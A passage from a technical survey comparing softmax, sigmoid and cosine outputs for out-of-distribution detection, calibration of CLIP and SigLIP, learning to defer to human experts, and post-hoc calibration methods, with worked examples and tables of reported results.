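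Adding a predicted scale to ordinary logits produced most of the total gain, 6.5 of 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.1 of 19.3 on CIFAR-100. Training with the scale fixed at 128 produced features that worked much worse on CIFAR-10, even though multiplying every cosine by 128 after training would not change how inputs rank by their largest cosine. Techapanurak and colleagues leave open why their method works so well.

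In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied cosines to networks that others had already trained with ordinary logits. In one version, they kept the class weights but removed all vector lengths and biases. In another, they also replaced each class's weights with the average feature vector of its training examples.

| Network and training data | AUROC, original network | AUROC, cosine with class weights | AUROC, cosine with class average |
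|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 79.8% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.0% | 89.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that length can harm detection because some unfamiliar inputs have long feature vectors. Removing the feature length, weight lengths and biases helped the WideResNet, but the DenseNet did five points worse on CIFAR-100. Because the experiment removed all three together, we can't tell which of them mattered. Whether feature length is useful probably depends on the network.

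Using the class average helped much more consistently. A likely reason is that the weights only need to separate the classes, while the average also contains whatever all the familiar images have in common. An unfamiliar image that lacks this common part has a lower cosine with every class average, even if its logits look normal. On CIFAR-100, the method's AUROC averaged 89.1% across six unfamiliar sets, compared with 87.6% for KNN and 80.3% for the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than KNN, and on ImageNet its FPR95 was 15 points below KNN's 54%.

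Nguyen and colleagues also argue from theory that a low cosine indicates an unfamiliar image. They consider a change in the weights that makes the network less certain about a typical cat, and ask how much it would also affect the output for a new image classified as a cat. This influence equals the cosine between the two images' feature vectors multiplied by a factor that depends on the softmax outputs. The factor differs between images, so the argument does not show that the cosine alone ranks images correctly by familiarity.

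### A distance kernel with binary cross-entropy

Distance can also produce a bounded score. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Their method, DUQ, gives class k the score

Kₖ = exp(−‖Wₖh − eₖ‖² / (2nσ²))

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights for that class, eₖ is the class center, n is the number of entries in the center and σ sets the width. The score is 1 at the center. It falls to 0.37 when the squared distance reaches 2nσ², and to 0.007 at five times that.

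DUQ uses these scores in binary cross-entropy in place of sigmoid outputs. The loss for the correct class is −log Kₖ, which is the squared distance divided by 2nσ², so training moves each example's features towards their class center. The centers are moving averages of the features. Unlike the sigmoid of a raw cosine, the kernel can take any value from almost 0 to 1, so it can in principle match the true class probability. All the scores can also be near zero for an unfamiliar input. DUQ adds a penalty that makes the scores respond to changes in the input, to keep unfamiliar inputs from being mapped to the same features as familiar ones.

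Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on Fashion-MNIST and tested whether it could detect MNIST digits. Its AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for an ensemble of five softmax networks. When Mukhoti and colleagues later used CIFAR-10 as training data, DUQ did worse than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, with an AUROC of 93.7% compared with 94.4% on SVHN, and 85.9% compared with 89.4% on CIFAR-100. They also object that DUQ confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. DUQ also needs far more weights because it has a separate matrix for each class. With 512 features, 512-dimensional centers and 1,000 classes, these matrices contain 262 million weights, while an ordinary last layer has about half a million.

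### Image-text models and the choice of captions

Cosines are the main output of image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, both of length one. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares it with every caption. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for those classes.

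CLIP learns from batches of web images and their captions. Its loss applies softmax to the scaled cosines, once to pick the right caption for each image and once to pick the right image for each caption. The scale is usually about 100 after training. SigLIP, a 2023 model from Google, instead treats every image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question. It applies a sigmoid to

t cos θ + b

and learns both the scale t and the bias b with binary cross-entropy.

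The bias matters because nearly all the image-caption pairings in a batch are mismatched. In a batch of about 8,000 images and their captions, the odds that a random caption belongs to a given image are about 1 to 8,000, which is a logit of −9. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), the paper that introduced SigLIP, starts with a scale of 10 and a bias of −10 so that training begins close to these odds. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% with these starting values, compared with 62.0% without a bias. Starting with a scale of 1 and a bias of 0 reduced it to 53.7%.

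Suppose a picture of a fox has cosines of 0.08 with a caption for "cat", 0.10 with "dog", 0.12 with "wolf" and 0.14 with "fox". The scale is 100 for both output functions, and the sigmoid has a bias of −13. The softmax columns show what happens when the user supplies only the first two captions and when the user supplies all four:

| Caption | Softmax, two captions | Softmax, four captions | Sigmoid, either list |
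|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Dog | 0.881 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Wolf | – | 0.117 | 0.269 |
| Fox | – | 0.865 | 0.731 |

Adding "fox" to the list lowers the softmax confidence in "dog" from 0.88 to 0.02, although the picture and the caption are the same. The sigmoid output for "dog" is 0.047 with either list, which correctly suggests a poor match even when "fox" is missing.

Many users of SigLIP give up this advantage. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies softmax to the scores of the candidate classes. The bias then cancels, and the confidence depends on the list of captions, as it does with CLIP.

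The sigmoid outputs aren't calibrated for every list of classes either. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so the ideal output is the probability that a caption and an image from the same training batch belong together. With ten equally common classes, the prior odds of a match are 1 to 9, compared with 1 to 8,000 in a training batch, so outputs that were right for the batches can be much too low for the list.

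### Measured calibration of CLIP and SigLIP

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, measured the expected calibration error of both kinds of model in zero-shot classification. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. The last two columns show the errors after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ImageNet:

| Dataset | OpenCLIP | SigLIP | OpenCLIP, rescaled | SigLIP, rescaled |
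|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Food-101 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and so on) | 5.2% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.5% | 12.7% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.7% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

SigLIP is better calibrated on six of the seven datasets before rescaling and worse calibrated on all seven afterwards. The ImageNet temperature raised SigLIP's calibration error on five datasets, probably because the model's original scale already suited them. The two models were also trained on different data, and SigLIP divides images into smaller patches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

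Baumann and colleagues' method replaces each image and caption vector with a distribution of vectors, derived from uncertainty in the last layer's weights. A wide distribution moves the expected cosine towards zero and lowers confidence. The method reduced OpenCLIP's average calibration error over the seven datasets from 6.2% to 2.3%, but SigLIP's only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, argue that SigLIP is the worse calibrated of the two when the list of classes is fixed, because its training scores each caption separately rather than against the others, but they give no calibration figures. They tested the models on 285 photographs of people sitting, standing or walking. SigLIP's zero-shot accuracy was at most 36.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while OpenCLIP reached 71.2%. SigLIP handled these captions badly, but this is weak evidence about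 sigmoid training in general.

Calibration also varies a lot within the CLIP family. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found CLIP generally miscalibrated and corrected the miscalibration with a single temperature. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) attributed an earlier, more favorable finding mainly to models trained on OpenAI's own data. Models trained on LAION-80M, a smaller public collection, were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers. But after temperature scaling, CLIP models as a group were better calibrated than the other models. Fine-tuning made them more accurate but increased their calibration error.

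### Maximum concept matching

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced maximum concept matching, the standard score for detecting unfamiliar images with CLIP. The score is the largest softmax output over the cosines, usually with a scale of 1 instead of CLIP's 100. A scale of 1 makes the outputs nearly uniform, so the four cosines of the fox picture give a score of 0.258, compared with 0.865 at a scale of 100.

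The low scale changes what the score measures. Cosines between images and captions lie in a narrow range, so for K captions the score is approximately

(1/K) exp(largest cosine − average cosine)

The concept-matching score compares the best caption with the average of the whole list. At a scale of 100, softmax confidence depends almost entirely on the few captions that score closest to the best one. Captions for similar classes, such as two dog breeds, therefore lower softmax confidence much more than they lower the concept-matching score.

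Tests on unfamiliar images and on the model's own mistakes give opposite results. The AUROCs below are for the same CLIP design (ViT-B/16) with captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *SimLabel* (Zou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports those for unfamiliar images, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports those for mistakes.

| Score | AUROC, unfamiliar images | AUROC, own mistakes |
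|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| Maximum concept matching | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| Maximum logit | 88.8% | 66.0% |

In CLIP, the maximum logit is the largest cosine multiplied by a constant, so both rank images in the same order. Maximum concept matching is best at detecting unfamiliar images, but softmax at the usual scale is much better at detecting mistakes, since a close second-highest score suggests that the label may be wrong. Dong and colleagues found the same order on average across ten other datasets (82.2%, 72.5% and 65.0%).

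For SigLIP, the maximum softmax probability detected mistakes with an average AUROC of 85.9% over those ten datasets. SigLIP was also more accurate than this CLIP model, which makes the two figures hard to compare. Dong and colleagues used a separate vision network to extract features from 16 labelled images per class, and averaged them within each class. They added the cosine between a new image's features and the predicted class's average to the softmax confidence, which raised the AUROC to 87.0% for CLIP and 90.4% for SigLIP.

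The choice of captions also affects detection. Zou and colleagues add the image's average cosine with captions for similar classes, such as other kinds of shark for "great white shark". An image of a real shark should match most of these captions, while an unfamiliar image may match one by accident. Their best version raised the AUROC from 90.6% to 91.9% and lowered FPR95 from 43.6% to 36.5%. The choice of image-text model can matter more. With 100 ImageNet classes, the AUROC of maximum concept matching was only 83.4% on AltCLIP and 69.5% on GroupViT. Zou and colleagues did not test SigLIP. Its largest sigmoid output would rank images in the same order as its largest cosine, because the scale and bias are the same for every image.

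The largest cosine sometimes works better than maximum concept matching. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) reports that the largest cosine works well after fine-tuning, especially when the classes are similar to one another. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two scores on three medical models. Maximum concept matching did better in six of nine tests, but many AUROCs for both scores were near or below 50%. On QuiltNet, a model for tissue images, the largest cosine detected ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 83.2%, compared with 51.9% for maximum concept matching.

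This is probably because each of these tests had only two familiar classes, such as benign tissue and cancer. With two captions, softmax ranks images only by the gap between the two cosines, so a holiday photograph that matches neither caption well can score as high as a tissue sample.

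## Tasks that need probabilities summing to one

A detector only needs a score that ranks inputs. Comparing the expected costs of two actions requires a probability for every possible outcome, and if the outcomes exclude one another, those probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and a doctor has to choose between two drugs. The costs, in thousands of euros, are:

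| Drug | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Broad | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For this patient, a classifier computes the logits 1.39, 0 and −0.85. Softmax turns them into 0.737, 0.184 and 0.079, so the expected loss of the narrow drug is 0.737 × 1 + 0.263 × 9 = 3.1. The broad drug has a loss of 4 in every case. If the softmax outputs are right, the doctor should choose the narrow drug.

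The sigmoids of the same logits are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 1.6. Putting them into the same formula gives 8.0 for the narrow drug and 6.4 for the broad one, so the broad drug now looks cheaper. The 6.4 is wrong, because the broad drug always costs 4.

The same sigmoids can also favor the narrow drug. That drug is the better choice whenever the probability of disease A is above 0.625, and the sigmoid for A is 0.8. The two calculations disagree because the sigmoids imply two different probabilities that the patient does not have A. Subtracting the sigmoid for A from 1 gives 0.2, while adding the sigmoids for the other diseases gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

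The sigmoid output for A is only 1.1 times its softmax output, but the one for C is 3.8 times its softmax output. Because these factors differ, dividing the sigmoid outputs by their sum of 1.6 doesn't help. It gives 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19, and an expected cost of 5.0 for the narrow drug. If every output were too large by the same factor, both expected costs would be 1.6 times too high, and the choice would not change.

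Costs calculated from softmax probabilities are always consistent, but they can still be wrong. In a network trained with binary cross-entropy, sigmoid outputs that sum to far from one are a sign that the probabilities may be wrong. Softmax removes this sign because its outputs always sum to one.

### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a system either classifies a case itself or hands it to a human expert. The training data contain the expert's answers as well as the correct labels, so the system can learn which cases the expert handles well. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely class.

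Mozannar and Sontag's method of 2020 adds a logit for deferring to the K class logits and applies softmax to all K + 1. Its loss is minus the log of the correct class's output. If the expert was right, it also adds −log p, where p is the output for deferring. Suppose that for some kind of input class k has probability qₖ and the expert is right with probability a. The expected loss is then

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ − a log p

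The weights qₖ and a add up to 1 + a, and the loss is lowest when each output equals its weight divided by this total:

pₖ = qₖ / (1 + a) and p = a / (1 + a)

For class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.39, 0.11 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferring, so the system correctly defers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which extends the method to experts whose accuracy changes over time, points out that the common denominator does not affect which output is largest.

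The difficulty comes when a user also wants to know how reliable the expert is. Solving the last equation for a gives

a = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy cannot exceed 1, so an ideal p never exceeds one half. But softmax allows any p below 1, and p = 0.6 gives an estimated accuracy of 1.5. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

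They propose a separate sigmoid for each class and one more trained to predict whether the expert is right. This last sigmoid's estimate is always between 0 and 1. In the same simulation, its expected calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the softmax estimate after they capped it at 1.

Using p itself as the estimate works much worse. When the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the calibration error was 37.2% for p, 3.3% for p / (1 − p) and 1.7% for the sigmoid. Most of the error for p follows from the formula for the ideal output. When the expert is always right, the ideal p is only 0.5, which is 50 points too low. Across seven of the ten classes, this alone adds 35 points to the calibration error.

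Verma and Nalisnick also used HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. Their "expert" was a second network that also received information such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and actual errors was 8.0 with sigmoids and 26.7 with softmax. Overall accuracy with sigmoids was about the same as with softmax, or higher, on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech.

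The drawback is that the class outputs no longer form a distribution. Verma and Nalisnick use only the largest output to estimate the probability that the predicted class is right. That is enough to decide whether to defer, but not to compare drugs whose harms depend on which disease the patient has.

### A softmax that treats the expert separately

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) prove that the impossible accuracies affect any consistent loss of this type that treats the K + 1 outputs interchangeably, even one built from sigmoids. They therefore argue that softmax is not the cause. Such a loss gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy that either has no upper limit or is a modified version of an estimate with no upper limit. Only one class can be correct, but the expert and the most likely class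 can both be right, so the expert's accuracy and the class probabilities should not have to sum to one together.

Their alternative applies ordinary softmax to the class logits alone. For the expert, it uses

exp(g) / (exp(g) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − exp(z_max))

where g is the deferral logit. The denominator leaves out the largest class logit. The expert's output is always between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the largest class output exactly when g exceeds the largest class logit. The training loss is cross-entropy for the classes plus binary cross-entropy for whether the expert is right.

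Here are the estimates for the class logits (2, 1, 0) and a deferral logit of 3:

| Method | Probability of the top class | Accuracy of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all four logits | 0.665 | 1.81 |
| Separate sigmoids | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.665 | 0.844 |

All three methods defer, but only the asymmetric softmax gives both a class distribution and a possible accuracy. (Networks trained with the different losses would not normally learn the same logits.)

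Cao and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. They also used real people's answers for HateSpeech (tweets) and ImageNet-16H (distorted photographs). In the table, "symmetric sigmoids" is a sigmoid loss that treats all K + 1 outputs alike, and the separate sigmoids are Verma and Nalisnick's method. The last three columns give the calibration error of the estimated expert accuracy.

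| Loss | CIFAR-100, wrong answers | CIFAR-100, cases not deferred | CIFAR-100, calibration error | HateSpeech, calibration error | ImageNet-16H, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original softmax | 24.1% | 60.3% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Symmetric sigmoids | 25.3% | 69.1% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| Separate sigmoids | 22.8% | 79.8% | 6.1% | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 92.6% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 8.1% |

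The asymmetric softmax has the lowest calibration error in all three tests. Its lead over the separate sigmoids is largest on ImageNet-16H, at 3.4 points, though both averages come from five runs and have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points. On HateSpeech the lead is smaller than the standard errors. A clearer advantage is that it defers far fewer CIFAR-100 images for about the same accuracy, which matters if the expert's time is limited. When at most 10% of the images could be deferred, the asymmetric softmax's error rate stayed at 22.5%, while that of the separate sigmoids rose to 27.2%.

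The symmetric sigmoids are a problem for Cao and colleagues' explanation. Their theorem implies that the symmetric sigmoid loss also has an unbounded estimate, yet it was nearly as well calibrated as the separate sigmoids and much better calibrated than the original softmax. Symmetry allows estimates that are not valid probabilities, but how often they occur must also depend on the output function.

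Both papers also omit a simpler repair, which is to fit an increasing function from p to the expert's actual accuracy on held-out cases. One could do this because the expert is either right or wrong in each case. Verma and Nalisnick write that they know of no general procedure for recalibrating the softmax version, and Cao and colleagues compare all the methods without recalibration. For a system that already uses the original softmax, fitting this function would take much less computation than retraining.

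The original softmax loss is still in use. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, describes the loss as common and extends it to several experts with one deferral logit each. Each ideal output is a weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so adding experts makes the outputs smaller. With three experts who are each right 90% of the time, the weights add up to 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. A class with a probability of 0.95 then has an ideal output of 0.257 and each expert has 0.243, so the class's five-point advantage shrinks to 1.4 points.

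*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) argues for keeping softmax on the classes and scoring the experts separately. In its example, three class sigmoids of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 add up to 2.19, and the best expert's estimated accuracy is 0.70. Because 0.77 exceeds 0.70, the sigmoid system answers the case itself. Softmax on the same logits gives the top class only 0.40, so the system defers to the expert. The paper acknowledges that ideal sigmoids would sum to one, so the example shows an error that can occur before training reaches that ideal, without measuring how often it occurs.

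Other recent work has moved away from calibration. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists extensions of deferral to experts absent from the training data, to numerical predictions and to consulting several experts about one case. Its own system learns how accurate people are from delayed feedback on the cases it sends them, and the paper evaluates that system by the quality of its deferral decisions rather than by calibration error.

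### Calibrating each class and dividing by the sum

Anyone who needs a distribution from a one-vs-all classifier can correct its outputs on held-out data. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, trace the most common method to a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan. The method fits a separate curve for each class that maps the class's output to how often that class is correct, then divides the corrected values by their sum. The curve can be a sigmoid with a fitted slope and offset (Platt scaling), a rising step function (isotonic regression) or the observed frequency in each of several bins (histogram binning).

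Dividing the calibrated outputs by their sum makes them add up to one but can undo the calibration. Suppose the curves change the patient's outputs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Disease A then occurs in 70% of the patients who receive 0.7 for it. But the three values add up to 1.2, and dividing by 1.2 lowers 0.7 to 0.58. This changes the decision, because the narrow drug is cheaper only when the probability of disease A is above 0.625. For a patient whose other outputs are smaller, the division might instead raise 0.7 to 0.75.

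Gupta and Ramdas measured the effect with histogram binning. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the calibration error averaged over the classes was 0.46% before correction. It fell to 0.28% with binning alone but rose to 0.50% when they also divided by the sum. Temperature scaling gave 0.42%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, with errors of 0.22%, 0.16%, 0.23% and 0.20%. (These errors are small because most outputs for most classes are close to zero.)

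Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, keep the division but take it into account when fitting the curve. One of their methods uses a single rising curve for all classes and chooses it so that the outputs are as good as possible after division. They ranked eight methods on each of several networks by the Brier score. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

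| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Separate curves, then division | Curve fitted with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Food-101 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

Fitting a separate calibration curve to each class works better than temperature scaling with ten classes but worse with a hundred or more, and on ImageNet it works worse than leaving the outputs uncorrected. This is probably because each class has few held-out examples when there are many classes, while temperature scaling fits a single number to all the examples.

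*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, also found that the number of classes matters. When there were few classes, good separate curves for each class did about as well as methods that correct all the classes together, but they did much worse on image data. The best method overall, structured matrix scaling, lets each class's corrected logit depend on the outputs for all the classes and penalizes unnecessary complexity. It beat about 95% of the competing methods on an average image task.

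Temperature scaling is a good default but not the best method. Two methods that fit a separate curve for each class ranked fourth and fifth on average over the three main multiclass benchmarks in *CalArena*, ahead of temperature scaling. One of them, Platt scaling, has only two parameters per class.

Berta and colleagues also found that correcting raw logits never worked significantly better than correcting the logarithms of softmax outputs, which lack the level common to all the logits. This was inevitable for temperature scaling, because a common shift still cancels after division by the temperature. But the result also held for two methods that scale classes differently, so the common level seems to add little to calibration on familiar images.

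All three studies corrected classifiers whose outputs already summed to one, so they are indirect evidence about sigmoid outputs. Another option for a one-vs-all network is to apply softmax with a temperature to its logits. If two exclusive classes have ideal sigmoid outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, plain softmax makes them overconfident, but a temperature of 2 restores the correct values exactly. With three classes, ideal sigmoid outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11 at a temperature of 1.65. The best temperature varies somewhat between inputs, so one value fitted on held-out data can only be approximately right.

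### Calibrating only the predicted class

Gupta and Ramdas suggest giving up the full distribution when users only need to know how far to trust the predicted label. Ordinary calibration is too weak even for that, because it averages accuracy over the predicted labels. In their example, a classifier predicts one disease for half the patients and another for the rest, always with a confidence of 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. The confidence matches the average accuracy of 60%, but it is off by 40 percentage points for each predicted disease.

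Their alternative, top-label calibration, requires the confidence to be right separately for each predicted label. They achieve this by grouping the held-out examples by predicted label and fitting a curve for each group. The predicted labels don't change, so accuracy stays the same. This gives one reliable number per patient, which is enough to choose between the two drugs above if the classifier predicts A, because the drugs' consequences depend only on whether the patient has A. It would not be enough if the consequences also differed between B and C.

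The method needs a lot of held-out data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, it lowered the top-label calibration error from 2.5% to 2.0%, compared with 2.2% for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100 it raised the error from 11.8% to 14.3%. Gupta and Ramdas had 5,000 held-out images, or about 50 per predicted class on CIFAR-100, so each of the 15 bins contained only three or four. Histogram binning followed by division did better on both datasets, with errors of 1.8% and 8.1%. So although the division harms calibration for individual classes, it can preserve or even improve calibration for the predicted class.

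### Adding a "none" outcome

A third repair adds an outcome for "none of these classes" by including a constant logit in the softmax. A constant of zero gives the same formula as assuming independent sigmoids and at most one correct label. The patient's outputs become 0.62, 0.16 and 0.07, with 0.16 for "none". These sum to one, so the doctor can compute expected costs again after deciding what each drug costs for a patient with none of the three diseases. If that cost is 9 for the narrow drug and 4 for the broad one, their expected costs are 4.02 and 4.00, so the extra outcome removes the narrow drug's advantage.

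Możejko, Susik and Karczewski (2018), in *Inhibited Softmax for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, used the output for "none" to detect unfamiliar inputs. They fixed the "none" logit at 1, which would raise the patient's "none" output from 0.16 to 0.33. Training contains no examples of "none", so the network can always lower its loss by raising all the other logits together. To counter this, they removed the biases from the last layer, replaced the ReLUs before it with units that respond only to a narrow range of inputs, and rewarded the network for strong responses to training examples.

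When an input produces no response and the logits of all ten classes are zero, a "none" class with a constant logit of 1 gets an output of 2.72 / 12.72 = 0.21, even though the input may resemble nothing in the training data.

When the "none" output of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 was used as a score for detecting SVHN house numbers, its AUROC was 93.1%, compared with 86.6% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network and 94.6% for an ensemble of five. It was worse at detecting the network's own mistakes on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 85.0% compared with 87.5%. The extra logit is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the method failed to detect unfamiliar inputs properly when Możejko and colleagues replaced the new units with ReLUs. They did not test the new units with ordinary softmax, which would have separated the effect of the units from that of the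 logit.

### When several answers are right

Probabilities that sum to one are misleading when more than one outcome can be true. Suppose a chest X-ray clearly shows both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and a system alerts a doctor to any condition whose probability reaches 0.6. Softmax outputs can trigger at most one of the two alerts, and neither if the probability is split evenly. Sigmoid outputs of 0.95 for each condition would trigger both.

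The cost formula that failed for exclusive diseases works here. If each finding has probability 0.95 and costs 10 to treat, the expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19. Expected costs add whether or not the findings are independent. But if treating both together costs less, the doctor also needs the probability that both are present, which the two sigmoid outputs only limit to between 0.90 and 0.95.

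A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words and word fragments. It applies softmax to one logit per token, chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Drawing a token at random requires probabilities that sum to one, and so does calculating the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the outputs summed to 1.6 at every step, the products for all possible ten-token texts would sum to 1.6¹⁰, or about 110.

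Many tokens can be acceptable at the same point in a text. If asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model might give a probability of 0.25 to each of four openings, "Shakespeare", "William", "It" and "The", all of which can begin a correct answer. If asked for the year of an obscure battle, it might give 0.25 to each of four years because it has no reliable information. The maximum softmax probability is 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits in both cases, although in the first the model is uncertain only about the wording.

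Separate sigmoids could in principle give each of the four openings 0.9 and each of the four years 0.25, but training a language model with binary cross-entropy on ordinary text would not produce these outputs. The text contains only one next token at each position, just as an ImageNet photograph has only one label, so the ideal sigmoid output for each opening is again 0.25. To learn that all four openings are acceptable, the model would need training data that mark them all as correct.

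Raw logits are not a dependable substitute either. Their common level could differ between the two questions, but cross-entropy does not determine that level, so a threshold on it would need testing on each model.

One can also keep softmax and change the outcomes by sampling several complete answers, grouping those with the same meaning and using each group's share of the answers as its probability. Every answer about *Hamlet* would then fall into one group with a probability of 1, while the four years would remain separate at about 0.25 each. This takes more compute because the model has to generate several answers, and it does not detect an error that the model repeats every time.
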